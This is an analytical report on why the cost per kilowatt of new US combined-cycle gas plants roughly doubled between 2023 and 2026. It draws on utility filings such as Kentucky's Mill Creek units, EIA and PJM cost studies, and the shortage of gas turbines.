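# The rising cost per kilowatt of new combined-cycle gas plants, 2023–2026

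## What a plant's cost per kilowatt includes

A combined-cycle plant burns natural gas in one turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam that drives a second. Utilities and analysts compare the price of building these plants in dollars per kilowatt ($/kW), which is the construction cost divided by the plant's generating capacity. At $1,000/kW, a one-gigawatt (million-kilowatt) plant costs $1 billion. New plants in the United States usually cost $1,000/kW around 2023. By 2026, utilities and developers, many of them planning for electricity demand from AI data centers, were reporting $2,000 to $2,600/kW. The standard estimate from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, was still close to $1,000/kW.

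Some of that gap could be a matter of definition. Two people can honestly quote quite different figures for the same plant because only one of them has counted the interest or the pipeline.

### The plant and its bill

The gas turbine works much like a jet engine. It draws in air, compresses it, burns gas in it and lets the hot mixture expand through rows of blades, which turn a generator. In a simple-cycle plant, the exhaust then goes up the stack. In a combined-cycle plant, it first passes through a heat-recovery boiler, which turns water into steam for a second turbine.

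The boiler and steam turbine in a combined-cycle plant generate roughly 200 more megawatts from heat that would otherwise be lost. In EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), a large simple-cycle turbine has a capacity of 419 megawatts and burns 9,142 British thermal units (Btu) of fuel per kilowatt-hour. The report's combined-cycle plant with one gas turbine has a capacity of 627 megawatts and burns 6,226 Btu per kilowatt-hour. At full power, the two plants therefore use gas at nearly the same rate, about 3.8 and 3.9 billion Btu an hour.

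The owner buys the gas and steam turbines, their generators, and the boiler. The plant also needs transformers to raise the voltage to that of the grid, and switchgear to connect it to the grid and disconnect it when something fails. The owner also pays for foundations, pipework, buildings, construction labor, and the fees of the firm that engineers and manages the project. Contingency is an allowance for work not yet fully specified and for prices that may change. Owner's costs are what the buyer spends directly on items such as land, permits, studies, lawyers and insurance.

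According to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2024), the plant itself, together with engineering fees and contingency, makes up roughly 75 to 90% of the capital a project needs. Adding owner's costs brings the share to about 85 to 95%, and interest during construction accounts for the rest. The ranges are broad because they cover nuclear, renewable and storage projects as well as gas.

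### Overnight cost, and why two figures differ

Overnight cost is the full cost of a plant except interest, as if it were built in a single night. EIA's overnight costs include contingency and owner's costs but exclude interest during development and construction. The measure is useful for comparing a plant that takes two years to build with one that takes six, but it is lower than what the owner will eventually spend. When a utility quotes a cost to its regulator, the figure may or may not include financing costs.

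Cost estimates also differ in whether they include future inflation. An estimate in "2025 dollars" uses the 2025 price level, regardless of when the plant is due to open. A project budget is more often in nominal dollars, which are the sums the owner expects to pay each year, including inflation. The consultancy E3 (2026) gives its median of about $2,500/kW for new combined-cycle plants in nominal dollars, so that figure is not comparable with one in 2025 dollars until it is converted.

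A plant's cost per kilowatt depends partly on how its capacity is measured. A gas turbine produces more power on cold days than on hot ones because cold air is denser. EIA lists temperature, humidity and air pressure as influences on available capacity, and corrects for them by region. Suppose a $2.5 billion plant can deliver 1,000 megawatts in winter and 920 in summer. It costs $2,500/kW by its winter rating and about $2,720/kW by its summer rating. Many plants also have extra burners in the exhaust duct that raise output at peak times, and counting that extra capacity lowers the cost per kilowatt.

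Cost per kilowatt also depends on the plant's layout and site. In EIA's 2025 figures, a plant with two gas turbines sharing one steam turbine costs about 6% less per kilowatt than a plant with one gas turbine and one steam turbine. A plant built at a retired coal station may be able to use the existing grid connection, while one on undeveloped land may need miles of new transmission line. Some budgets include that line, but others leave it to a separate project.

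### The pipeline

Cost estimates leave out gas supply more often than any other item. Brendan Pierpont of the think tank Energy Innovation told Gas Outlook, in *Gas plant costs rise* (2026), that a new plant needs a lateral pipeline to connect it to a main one, which may then need more compressor stations. He said the plant probably also needs a "firm" contract, which reserves space on the pipeline so that the plant is not the first customer cut off in a winter storm.

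GridLab's *Hidden Cost of Gas Infrastructure Adds 30% in Extra Fees for Customers* (2026) announced a study of how much fuel infrastructure adds to the cost of a gas plant. GridLab, a nonprofit that gives technical advice on the grid, and the consultancy Current Energy Group examined seven utilities, in Colorado, Georgia, Kentucky, North Carolina, South Carolina, Virginia and Wisconsin. Each was planning new gas plants together with investments to get fuel to them. The study concluded that transporting, processing and storing the gas routinely adds 30% or more to the cost of a plant, and that regulators almost never see these costs in the proceedings where they approve one. In an opinion article, GridLab's Craighill (2026) wrote more loosely that pipeline, fuel and storage costs can add 30%. The release, however, refers to the infrastructure that delivers the fuel, and the gas that a plant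 burns over its life would cost far more than that.

The 30% figure seems better supported as a single case than as an average, because Gas Outlook attributes it to one proposed project in Wisconsin. Public cost figures from that state suggest which project it might be. *Environmental Assessment of the Oak Creek CT Project* (Tomaszewski, 2024) describes an application by the utility We Energies to build five gas turbines at Oak Creek, with a total capacity of up to 1,100 megawatts. The company's gas business also proposed a storage plant for liquefied gas in the same city, at $456.3 million according to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Oak Creek LNG Project*. The Citizens Utility Board of Wisconsin, a consumer advocate, put the total cost of the utility's new gas plants at more than $1.5 billion. The storage plant would cost about 30% of that, though the match may be a coincidence.

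If Oak Creek is the source, the percentage does not apply well to combined-cycle plants. The Oak Creek turbines are simple-cycle, and EIA's fuel figures imply that such a plant burns almost 50% more gas per kilowatt at full output than a combined-cycle plant, so it needs more pipeline and storage for its size. The gas business also justified the storage by its customers' needs at peak demand, so assigning its full cost to the power plants would overstate what they cost.

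A worked example for a combined-cycle plant gives a lower share. Robbins (2025), in *Southeast Utilities Are Signing Gas Capacity Contracts That Will Burden Customers for Decades*, took a plant of 1,360 megawatts with a construction cost of $1.96 billion. At its peak it would burn about 250,000 dekatherms of gas a day (a dekatherm is a million Btu). Robbins, who works for an advocacy group that opposes new gas commitments, assumed a firm contract for that amount at a published pipeline rate of about 46 cents per dekatherm per day. The utility owes the money whether or not it uses the space:

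250,000 × $0.45609 × 365 ≈ $41.6 million a year

At a 7% discount rate, 20 years of those payments have a present value of $441 million, or 22% of the construction cost. Actual contract rates are confidential, and some plants need contracts on two pipelines in a row, so the true figure could well be higher.

A few hundred dollars per kilowatt is a safer estimate of pipeline costs than a fixed 30% of the plant's cost, because pipeline space does not become more expensive when turbines do. Robbins's contract is worth about $324/kW, compared with roughly $1,440/kW for the plant. The same contract would add only 13% to the cost of a plant at $2,500/kW. An earlier opinion article in the trade publication Utility Dive allowed $500/kW for pipelines on top of a $2,000/kW plant, or 25%. As Pierpont pointed out, utilities often include these costs in the price of fuel, so anyone who adds them to the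 construction cost has to subtract them from the fuel bill to avoid counting them twice.

### How EIA arrives at its estimate

EIA's estimate is the benchmark for most others. In its 2025 outlook, a long-term projection of the US energy system, EIA put the overnight cost of a combined-cycle plant at $824/kW with two gas turbines and $875/kW with one, in 2024 dollars. In the next outlook, published in April 2026, it raised these figures by about 25%, to $1,032/kW and $1,086/kW, in 2025 dollars.

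Both editions start from the same engineering study, EIA's *Capital Cost and Performance Characteristics for Utility-Scale Electric Power Generating Technologies* (January 2024). EIA commissioned it from the firm Sargent & Lundy and released it with a notice that the views in it were the contractor's alone. The firm estimated the cost of a typical plant for each of 19 types. For the 2025 outlook, EIA updated those numbers with a producer price index for metals and metal products, so its estimates rise or fall with metal prices.

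For 2026 the agency raised the old combined-cycle figure by about 20% instead of ordering a new study. It based the increase on a cost study for PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic region, and then applied the metals index again. A 20% increase raises $824 to about $989. The index and the change from 2024 to 2025 dollars would account for the remaining 4% or so.

A cost estimate updated with a metals index reflects changes in steel and copper prices, but not what turbine makers can charge when their factories are fully booked. The estimate will therefore lag behind market prices when turbines are scarce.

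Timing matters at least as much, because the 2026 estimate describes plants that come online in 2026. EIA assumes that a combined-cycle plant takes three years to build, so the owners of these plants would have started around 2023 and ordered turbines at the prices of that time or earlier. About $1,000/kW may be quite reasonable for those plants, but it is a poor guide to what a buyer who orders today will pay. The estimate is also not high compared with EIA's past figures. The agency's February 2020 study, which the trade magazine POWER reported, gave $958/kW and $1,084/kW in dollars of that time, which bought more than 2025 dollars do.

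### From $1,032 toward $2,500

A utility might quote $2,500/kW, in nominal dollars, for a plant due to open in 2031. How much of the gap between that figure and EIA's $1,032/kW is due to differences in how the two are defined?

Inflation covers little. At 2% a year for six years,

$1,032 × 1.02⁶ ≈ $1,160

which is about $130 more, out of a gap of nearly $1,470. Prices would have to climb by some 16% a year to close it.

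Interest adds a similar amount. Suppose the owner spends the money evenly over four years and pays 7% annual interest, close to the 6.65% cost of capital in EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2025*. The average dollar is then outstanding for two years, so interest adds 14% to the cost, or nearly 15% with compounding. A three-year build would add between 10 and 11%. At 14%, the $1,160 becomes about $1,320.

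Now add GridLab's full 30% for gas infrastructure, generous as that probably is. The total reaches about $1,720/kW, still $780 short of the quote.

Even this comparison overstates how much the definitions explain, because it assumes that the $2,500 includes interest and pipelines, which it usually does not. IEEFA, an energy-finance research group critical of new gas plants, noted in April 2026 that the newest proposals cost at least $2,500/kW, generally before financing or any pipeline work. The fair comparison for such a quote is $1,160, which is more than $1,300 per kilowatt lower.

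## How much the reported cost has risen

At CERAWeek, an energy conference in Houston, NextEra Energy's chief executive, John Ketchum, said in March 2025 that the cost of building a gas plant had tripled. He said NextEra had built its last gas plant in 2022 for $785/kW, and that the same combined-cycle unit would now cost $2,400/kW. NextEra owns Florida Power and Light and is the largest wind and solar company in the United States. Gas Outlook's *Costs to build gas plants triple, says CEO of NextEra Energy* reports both figures, and S&P Global's *CERAWEEK* (2025) also reports the second.

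Ketchum was comparing the cost of a finished plant with the price of one not yet started. NextEra must have ordered the turbines for the first plant some time before 2022, while Ketchum said a company that wanted a new plant in March 2025 would have to wait until 2030 or later. Eight years of general inflation at 2% would turn $785 into about $920. If the $2,400 is in 2030 dollars, the cost rose by a factor of 2.6 after adjusting for inflation, compared with 3 before adjusting.

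His starting figure was also low, 18 to 28% below the $958 to $1,084/kW in EIA's February 2020 study. That is plausible for a company that has built 16 gigawatts of gas plants in two decades, but few other buyers could have matched it. $2,400 is 2.2 to 2.5 times EIA's figures.

In 2025, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies cited higher estimates from Ketchum's company, NextEra, and wrote that the cost could reach $3,000/kW if Congress repealed the tax credits for renewable energy. Congress has since begun to phase those credits out, and by the summer of 2026 two Kentucky utilities were reporting quotes of $3,000/kW and more, though costs may have risen for other reasons.

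### Two units at Mill Creek

A fairer test would compare the cost of the same plant bought twice by the same company for the same site. Two new units at the Mill Creek station in Louisville come close to this. The station belongs to Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities (LG&E and KU), sister companies owned by PPL Corporation. Each unit has one gas turbine and one steam turbine, and the companies call the designs nearly identical.

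LG&E and KU broke ground on the first, Mill Creek 5, in November 2024 (LG&E and KU, 2024). The 640-megawatt unit should open in 2027. GridLab's *The New Reality of Power Generation* (2025), a study of plant costs in regulatory filings, lists it at $913.4 million, or $1,427/kW. The companies applied to build the second, Mill Creek 6, in February 2025. They put the cost of that 645-megawatt unit, due in 2031, at $1,415 million, or $2,194/kW. The cost per kilowatt rose 54% in the roughly two years between the announcements.

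The Kentucky Public Service Commission approved Mill Creek 6 in October 2025. In a separate order that December, it told the companies to give written notice if the cost rose by more than 5% (Kentucky Public Service Commission, 2025). Howland (2026), in *PPL utilities disclose 19% cost increase for Kentucky gas-fired power project*, reported that a year later the companies raised their estimate by 19% to $1.68 billion, or about $2,600/kW, which is 83% more than Mill Creek 5.

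At a meeting in April 2026, the companies said that the "power island" for Mill Creek 6 (the turbines, generator and boiler) was running about 12% above the filed cost, and that a buyer starting then would pay about 28% above it (Kentucky Public Service Commission, 2026). They put market prices for the main construction contract about 15% above the filing. These are the project's two largest parts, so increases of 12% and 15% should not produce the overall increase of 19%. Some price probably rose again after April, most likely construction, because bids for that contract arrived at the end of May.

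News From The States put the combined cost of Mill Creek 6 and a sister unit, Brown 12, at $2.798 billion, including related transmission work. If the $913 million for Mill Creek 5 excludes such work, the 83% increase is somewhat too high. The companies' own comparison suggests that the distortion is small, since they put the increase between their 2022 and 2025 applications at about 50%. The later 19% increase is not affected, because it compares costs for the same project.

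The $2,600/kW figure is still an estimate. By the end of June 2026, the companies had spent $43.4 million on Mill Creek 6, about 3% of its original budget, and they plan to start construction in June 2027.

### What a new buyer would pay

In August 2025, LG&E and KU reserved the turbine and generator for Mill Creek 6, which gave them a place in the production schedule of the manufacturer, GE Vernova. Companies without a reservation face higher prices. In the April presentation, LG&E and KU put the "all in" cost of a large modern combined-cycle plant at $2,500 to $2,600/kW. In their progress report *Mill Creek Unit 6* (2026), filed at the end of July, they wrote that the overnight cost for projects with no turbine reservation had risen from $2,800 to more than $3,000/kW, and that they had seen examples above $3,200.

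These numbers are rough. The $2,800 comes from a report by LG&E and KU (2026) on March and April, the same weeks in which the April presentation gave $2,500 to $2,600. An overnight cost should also be the lower of the two, since it leaves out interest. The companies were probably passing on individual quotes rather than an average, so the apparent 20% jump between April and July is weak evidence of how fast the cost is rising. The level is easier to believe, because another utility has since filed a higher cost.

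In November 2026, Kentucky Power asked for approval to build a combined-cycle plant for $2.81 billion. According to The Louisville Focal's *Kentucky Power Seeks Approval for $2.8 Billion Gas Plant to Power Eastern* (2026), the plant would produce up to 769 megawatts and open in 2031. At that capacity, it would cost about $3,650/kW. The total may include pipelines, transmission or interest that other utilities budget separately, so higher prices may not explain the whole difference from Mill Creek 6.

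PPL's spending plans are also consistent with higher costs. Marcellus Drilling News (2026), in *PPL Adds Another 645-MW Gas Plant in Kentucky*, reports that the company raised its four-year capital plan by $2 billion, mostly for one more 645-megawatt unit, due in 2032. If the unit accounted for all of the $2 billion, it would cost $3,100/kW. This is only a loose check, because part of the money is for other things and some of the unit's cost may be incurred after the plan ends.

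### Filings in other states

The table compares the Kentucky units with plants in Texas, Kansas and Indiana. Every row except the last two comes from GridLab's study. The study's dates are when the owners announced the projects, and some of the costs may be later updates.

| Plant | State | Announced or revised | Size (MW) | In-service year | Cost ($/kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange County | Texas | September 2021 | 1,215 | 2026 | 1,300 |
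| Mill Creek 5 | Kentucky | January 2023 | 640 | 2027 | 1,427 |
| Legend | Texas | June 2024 | 754 | 2028 | 2,125 |
| McNew | Kansas | September 2024 | 710 | 2030 | 2,255 |
| Cooper | Kentucky | November 2024 | 745 | 2030 | 1,768 |
| Cayuga | Indiana | February 2025 | 1,476 | 2029–2030 | 2,256 |
| Brown 12 | Kentucky | February 2025 | 645 | 2030 | 2,144 |
| Mill Creek 6 | Kentucky | February 2025 | 645 | 2031 | 2,194 |
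| Kentucky Power's new plant | Kentucky | November 2026 | up to 769 | 2031 | about 3,650 |
| Mill Creek 6, revised | Kentucky | December 2026 | 645 | 2031 | about 2,600 |

Reported costs jumped rather than rising steadily. The two plants announced by early 2023 cost $1,300 and $1,427/kW, while almost all those announced from mid-2024 to early 2025 cost between $2,100 and $2,300/kW. The clearest example is Legend, which is expected to open only a year after Mill Creek 5 but costs nearly 50% more per kilowatt.

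Cooper, a project of the East Kentucky Power Cooperative, is the exception at $1,768/kW. Its total budget is $1,317 million, only 7% less than the original budget for Mill Creek 6. Its cost per kilowatt is lower mostly because its capacity is 100 megawatts larger. The cooperative may have chosen a bigger machine or may be counting output from extra burners that LG&E and KU leave out. Either way, Cooper is weak evidence that anyone could still buy a plant at the old price in late 2024.

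### Why the surveys disagree

GridLab drew its data from integrated resource plans, which are utilities' long-term plans for meeting demand, and from applications for permission to build. For combined-cycle projects due to open between 2026 and 2031, it fitted a straight line to cost per kilowatt against opening year. Costs rose with opening year, and the trend was statistically significant. Plant size, turbine manufacturer and the other variables it tested had no significant effect. GridLab acknowledges that its dataset is small. It also had to assume that nearly all the costs were in opening-year dollars.

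A line fitted to the ten combined-cycle projects that GridLab published, a subset of its full data, rises by about $160/kW for each later year of opening. That trend depends entirely on two plants, Orange County and Mill Creek 5, which their owners had planned before the market changed. The other eight open between 2028 and 2031, and the later ones cost no more than the earlier ones. Cost seems to depend on when the buyer fixed the price, and the opening year is a stand-in for that date, so it would be a mistake to extend the line to predict the cost of a plant in 2035.

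The research firm BloombergNEF, which also worked from utility filings, found that the cost of new US gas plants rose 66% between 2023 and 2025, to $2,157/kW (Marshall 2026, *Cost of building US gas plants spikes 66%, report says*). This implies a cost of about $1,300/kW in 2023. The increase is close to that in the table, where the typical plant announced in 2024 or early 2025 costs about 60% more than the two older ones.

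Much of the disagreement over whether costs have doubled comes from the common belief that a plant cost $1,000/kW in 2023. A rise from $1,000/kW to $2,157/kW is 116%, but utilities buying plants around 2023 were already reporting $1,300 or $1,400/kW. The $1,000 figure applies to slightly older plants and appears in standard estimates such as EIA's.

The investment bank Lazard gives a lower range than BloombergNEF, although its study is newer. In Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), published in July, a new combined-cycle plant costs $1,450 to $2,100/kW. Lazard also cites market quotes of $2,400 to $2,600/kW for early-stage projects that would open after 2028. It says its capital costs rose this year but have not yet reached those quotes, perhaps because the more expensive projects are still in planning and development. It expects further increases in future editions as those projects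 go ahead, along with some return to normal prices.

Mill Creek 6 shows how long the delay can be. LG&E and KU reserved its turbine in August 2025 and signed the power island contract in June 2026, about five years before the plant is due to start in June 2031. A survey of plants that open in 2031 will therefore include a turbine price from 2025 or 2026. Similarly, a survey of plants opening in 2026 includes prices from the early 2020s. The delay is also getting longer. By April 2026, GE Vernova was selling mid-2031 production slots for plants that would open in mid-2033.

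The delay explains most of the apparent conflict between the sources. Plants that open in 2026 and 2027 cost $1,116 to $1,427/kW in GridLab's full data. Utilities that applied to build in 2024 and early 2025 mostly reported $2,100 to $2,300. Quotes from 2026 range from about $2,400 to more than $3,000. An average across all these projects doesn't reflect any actual buyer's position. It will be too low for anyone about to order while prices are rising, and too high for some years after prices fall.

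Public forecasts were also too low. GridLab notes that the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a federal research center, projected in 2024 that a plant opening in 2030 would cost $1,398/kW in 2022 dollars. At 2% annual inflation, that is $1,638/kW in 2030 dollars, about $500/kW less than LG&E and KU were planning to pay for Brown 12.

### Who gains from a high figure

NextEra would benefit if customers and lawmakers thought gas was expensive. In the appearance where Ketchum gave the $2,400 figure, he also said that renewables were cheaper and available immediately, and he urged Congress to keep the tax credits. But NextEra also runs 26 gigawatts of gas plants and knows what they cost to build. Lazard found quotes of the same size a year later, which supports his figure. His claim is weak because he compared that figure with the cost of an unusually cheap plant.

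GridLab wants a rapid shift to a low-carbon grid, and its study recommends that planners look harder at solar, wind and batteries. But the study's cost figures come from the utilities' own documents, which anyone can check, so any bias would come from which projects it selected. BloombergNEF's own study of filings found nearly the same increase, so selection does not seem to have distorted the result much.

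State regulators let a utility earn a return on what it invests, so a more expensive plant can mean more profit. Before approval, though, the utility has a reason to keep its estimate low, because a high one makes the alternatives look better. LG&E and KU won approval for Mill Creek 6 at $2,194/kW without a signed construction contract, and the reported cost rose afterwards. GridLab had warned about this the month before the approval and recommended that regulators require a signed contract by the time a utility applies.

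In their July report, LG&E and KU acknowledged that the cost of Mill Creek 6 was rising but said it still compared favorably with similar projects at $3,000 to $3,200/kW. A high market price helps a utility defend a project that is over budget, so there is reason to be more cautious about those market figures than about the $1.68 billion for Mill Creek 6, which the companies will have to justify to their regulator.

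### The like-for-like increase

Mill Creek gives the best measure, because the buyer, the site and the design stay almost the same. The remaining difference is that one unit opens four years after the other, and the later budget includes the inflation in between. At 2% a year, Mill Creek 5 would cost

$1,427 × 1.02⁴ ≈ $1,545

in the dollars of 2031. The original estimate for Mill Creek 6 was 42% above that, and the December 2026 estimate is 69% above it. With inflation at 3%, the second figure falls to 62%. Between early 2023 and the end of 2026, then, the price of the same plant rose by roughly 80% in nominal terms and by 60 to 70% after general inflation. Missing transmission costs in the older budget would lower both figures a little.

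That increase applies to a company that reserved its turbine in 2025. If a company started in mid-2026 and paid $3,000 to $3,200/kW for a plant opening in 2033, its cost would be 2.1 to 2.2 times what LG&E and KU paid per kilowatt for Mill Creek 5, or 1.9 to 2 times after adjusting for 2% annual inflation.

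## Why the plants became more expensive

Rising gas turbine prices explain only about a quarter to a third of the increase, although utilities and analysts usually blame them. The price of a turbine is on course to triple between 2019 and 2027, but the turbine makes up a modest part of a combined-cycle plant's cost. Much of the rest of the increase probably comes from construction and other equipment, for which fewer public figures are available.

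### The turbine shortage

Three companies dominate the market for large gas turbines: GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan. For two decades they had little reason to expand. According to Luckow's *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (2026), US orders averaged less than 10 gigawatts a year over that period, then reached 51 gigawatts in 2025. Worldwide orders passed 100 gigawatts, the second-highest total on record. Global manufacturing capacity is only 60 to 70 gigawatts a year, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*.

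GE Vernova reported that its gas turbine backlog, including reservations, grew from 62 to 83 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025. It reached 100 gigawatts in the first quarter of 2026 and 116 by the end of June (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). In the second quarter of 2026, the company signed 20 gigawatts of orders and reservations and shipped three (Jaffe 2026). At that rate of shipment, the backlog would take almost ten years to clear. GE Vernova is taking reservations for 2031, so it must expect to ship about twice as fast. Jaffe also gives backlogs of 69 gigawatts for Siemens Energy and 35 gigawatts of large turbines for Mitsubishi. Together, the three companies' backlogs equal more than three years of the world's output.

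One obstacle to making more turbines is the supply of blades for their hottest section. Manufacturers cast each blade as a single metal crystal because ordinary metal slowly stretches in such heat. Wood Mackenzie calls this casting the industry's critical bottleneck because only a handful of suppliers can do it at scale.

All three turbine makers now charge reservation fees. LG&E and KU paid GE Vernova $25 million to reserve a turbine for a plant due in 2030, according to GridLab. For a 645-megawatt unit, that is

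$25,000,000 ÷ 645,000 kW ≈ $39/kW

or less than 2% of the plant's cost. Even if none of the fee counts toward the purchase, the price of the turbine matters far more.

### How much the turbine can explain

Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to cost $600/kW by the end of 2027, 195% more than in 2019. That implies an increase of just under $400/kW, from about $203/kW. If the cost of a whole plant rose by $1,400/kW, from $1,000 to $2,400, turbines would account for 28% of the increase. Even the full turbine price of $600/kW would equal only 43% of it.

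The true share may be lower, because turbine prices are often quoted per kilowatt of the turbine's own capacity, which is about two-thirds of a combined-cycle plant's output. If Wood Mackenzie's prices are quoted this way, the $397 increase is about $265 per kilowatt of plant, or 19% of the total. It is unclear which capacity Wood Mackenzie uses. Its 2019 price is close to what other analysts give per kilowatt of turbine, but its estimate that turbines make up 20 to 30% of a combined-cycle project's cost fits better if the $600 is per kilowatt of plant.

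A more expensive turbine also raises other costs of building a plant. *Brattle 2025 CONE Report for PJM* (Newell, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) estimates what new plants would cost in PJM's region. It was written by staff at the consultancy Brattle and at Sargent & Lundy, the engineering firm behind EIA's estimates. The report sets the construction contractor's fee at 10% of equipment and construction costs, and the contingency at 10% of those costs plus the fee. With those two items, each dollar spent on a turbine adds $1.21 to the plant's cost, and smaller percentages for development, spare parts and financing fees bring that to about $1.32.

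With these additions, turbines account for $350 to $525 of the $1,400 increase, or 25 to 37%. The contractor does no extra work when the same turbine costs more, but Newell and colleagues conclude that contractors can keep charging the same percentage because so few are qualified to build these plants.

### What the PJM study found

The study compared January 2025 prices with those in a 2022 study for PJM. The table shows the three largest changes among those with comparable published figures for both plant types. Amounts are in 2025 dollars per kilowatt of plant capacity, so the increases exclude general inflation.

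| Component | Combined-cycle, 2022 study | Combined-cycle, 2025 study | Simple-cycle, 2022 study | Simple-cycle, 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 137 | 234 | 225 | 409 |
| Construction labor | 262 | 305 | 116 | 152 |
| Grid connection | 22 | 55 | 22 | 55 |

In this breakdown, turbines make up 16% of the combined-cycle plant's overnight cost, less than construction labor, but 30% of the simple-cycle plant's. A Wood Mackenzie analyst called turbines "by far the largest driver of gas plant costs", which is true here only of the simple-cycle plant.

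The difference also explains why EIA's estimate rose 20% for combined-cycle plants but about 40% for simple-cycle plants. In *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), EIA applied the study's change for each component to its own older figures.

Newell and colleagues also found that the yearly revenue an owner needs from a new combined-cycle plant had risen 44% after inflation, from $566 to $813 per megawatt of capacity per day. Higher equipment costs, less the savings from a larger turbine model, added only $80 of this. Financing added $140, because construction takes longer, interest rates are higher and a tax break for new equipment had expired. Fixed running costs, including pipeline contracts, added $28. The $80 implies that construction costs themselves rose by some 14 to 18%, fairly close to EIA's 20%.

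Waiting for equipment also adds to the cost. Shortages lengthened the development of a combined-cycle plant by 18 months, to 50 months. In the region that covers most of PJM, the study's plant has an overnight cost of $1,419/kW, and financing it until it opens adds another $387/kW. The financing figure assumes a 9.5% cost of capital, for a company without a utility's guaranteed customers. Utilities' quotes usually exclude financing.

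The study is better evidence of which components became more expensive than of the total increase. Its plant would open in 2028, the same year as Entergy's Legend plant in Texas, which costs $2,125/kW. Prices were also rising quickly, and the combined-cycle plant's turbines became 28% more expensive between August 2024 and January 2025.

The same team lowered its estimate to $1,363/kW in *Updates to PJM's CONE and Net Energy and Ancillary Service Offset Parameters*, a November 2025 filing with the federal energy regulator. The cost per kilowatt fell because the plant's rated capacity grew by about 9%, while its total cost rose by roughly 5%. The revised design includes wet compression, which sprays water into the turbine's air intake to raise its output.

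### Labor and contractors

NextEra's John Ketchum said that the labor shortage had raised prices more than procurement delays had. The PJM study only partly supports this. Construction labor for a combined-cycle plant rose by $43/kW, less than half the increase for turbines. But labor remains the largest single cost, so a further 20% increase in labor costs would raise the total more than a 20% increase in turbine prices would.

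Labor costs also depend heavily on location. Construction labor for the study's plant costs about $310/kW in most of PJM's region and $440/kW around Chicago, a difference three times as large as the increase since 2022. A national average can therefore rise simply because companies propose more plants in expensive places.

The overruns at Mill Creek 6 fit Ketchum's claim better. By April 2026, its main construction contract exceeded the figure in the companies' filing by slightly more than its power island did, although a buyer without a reservation faced a steeper increase for the power island. Part of the contractors' increase may reflect materials rather than wages, since contractors also buy concrete, steel, pipes and cables.

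### Transformers, switchgear and tariffs

Transformers and switchgear have become much more expensive, but they account for a small part of a gas plant's cost. GridLab attributes the rise in transformer prices to copper and the special steel used in transformer cores. In the PJM study, grid connection costs rose by $33/kW, both because of transformer and cable prices and because new plants now require more upgrades to the surrounding network. The plant's own main transformers, together with pumps, tanks, compressors and other equipment in the same category, cost only about $82/kW. Even if the price of the whole category had doubled to reach that level, the increase would have added $41/kW.

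GridLab also notes that steel pipe prices more than doubled between 2020 and 2021. That increase helps explain why plants cost more in 2023 than in 2020, but it came too early to explain the jump after 2023.

Tariffs came too late to have started the rise. Utilities were already reporting more than $2,100/kW in 2024, before President Trump announced broad tariffs on April 2, 2025. Those tariffs, which the PJM study excludes, may have added to the cost since then. The study's plant contains about $560/kW of major equipment, so a 10% tariff on all of it would add $56/kW, or about $75/kW with the contractor's fee and other costs calculated as percentages. The actual increase would be smaller because the owner would not import all the equipment.

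On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and importers are due refunds. E3's *Resource Cost (RECOST) Model Updated for Q3 2026* (2026) lowered its assumed tariff rates as a result, but notes that several other tariffs remain and that more than one can apply to the same component. The cost estimate for Mill Creek 6 in Kentucky still rose again later in the year. Bobby Noble of EPRI told Utility Dive that restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz was also likely to affect the price and supply of turbine components.

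### Dividing up the increase

The increase of roughly $1,170/kW between the two Mill Creek units is the best total to break down by cause. The table combines the estimates above with general inflation of 2% a year over the four years between their openings. It includes the contractor's fee and other percentage-based charges where they apply.

| Cause | Increase ($/kW) |
|---|---|
| General inflation | about 120 |
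| Gas turbines | 350–525 |
| Construction labor, to January 2025 | about 60 |
| Grid connection | about 35 |
| Everything else | 430–600 |

General inflation accounts for only a tenth of the increase. The turbine figure is probably somewhat high because it relies on a price forecast for the end of 2027 and counts an increase that began in 2019, before the first Mill Creek purchase. The labor and grid figures come from the PJM region and may not match Kentucky's.

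The last row is large and probably includes the boiler, steam turbine and condenser, which together cost about $250/kW in the PJM study, slightly more than the gas turbines. If their prices had risen by the same 71% as the gas turbines', they would account for about $135 of the row. Higher labor costs since January 2025, tariffs and contractors' profits could explain much of the remainder. But no public breakdown shows how much each contributed, and the evidence does not establish that turbines caused most of the increase.

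### Whether the rise will last

All three turbine makers are expanding. According to Wood Mackenzie, GE Vernova is spending more than $160 million to raise its output from about 50 large turbines a year to between 70 and 80 by late 2026. Siemens Energy is running key factories around the clock and has announced a $1 billion investment in the United States. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity by 2028. Luckow estimates that manufacturers' plans could increase world production by roughly 30% by 2030. Applied to Wood Mackenzie's figure of 60 to 70 gigawatts a year, that increase would bring production to between 78 and 91 gigawatts.

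Whether the expanded factories can end the turbine shortage depends on demand. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy expects the world to install 110 to 120 gigawatts of gas turbines a year in the coming years. If so, the shortage will continue. Luckow, an analyst at S&P Global, expects additions of gas-fired capacity to peak at 96 gigawatts in 2030 and then settle at around 60 gigawatts a year. In that case, the factories could make far more turbines than buyers need. Luckow's forecast is probably the safer guide, because Siemens Energy gave its forecast to investors and had a reason to emphasize strong demand.

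In the early 2000s, independent companies ordered turbines in record numbers to build plants that would sell power on the open market, and the boom ended in overcapacity. GridLab reports that manufacturers want to avoid a repeat and prefer to expand existing factories. GE Vernova's $160 million is a modest sum, about a tenth of the cost of Mill Creek 6. This caution protects manufacturers if demand collapses, but it also keeps turbines scarce for longer.

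High prices have also attracted a competitor. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ansaldo Energia, an Italian manufacturer, is returning to the US. Ansaldo may take time to win many orders, because buyers prefer machines with a long record. Newell and colleagues based their plants on a GE turbine partly because the industry had years of experience with that family of turbines.

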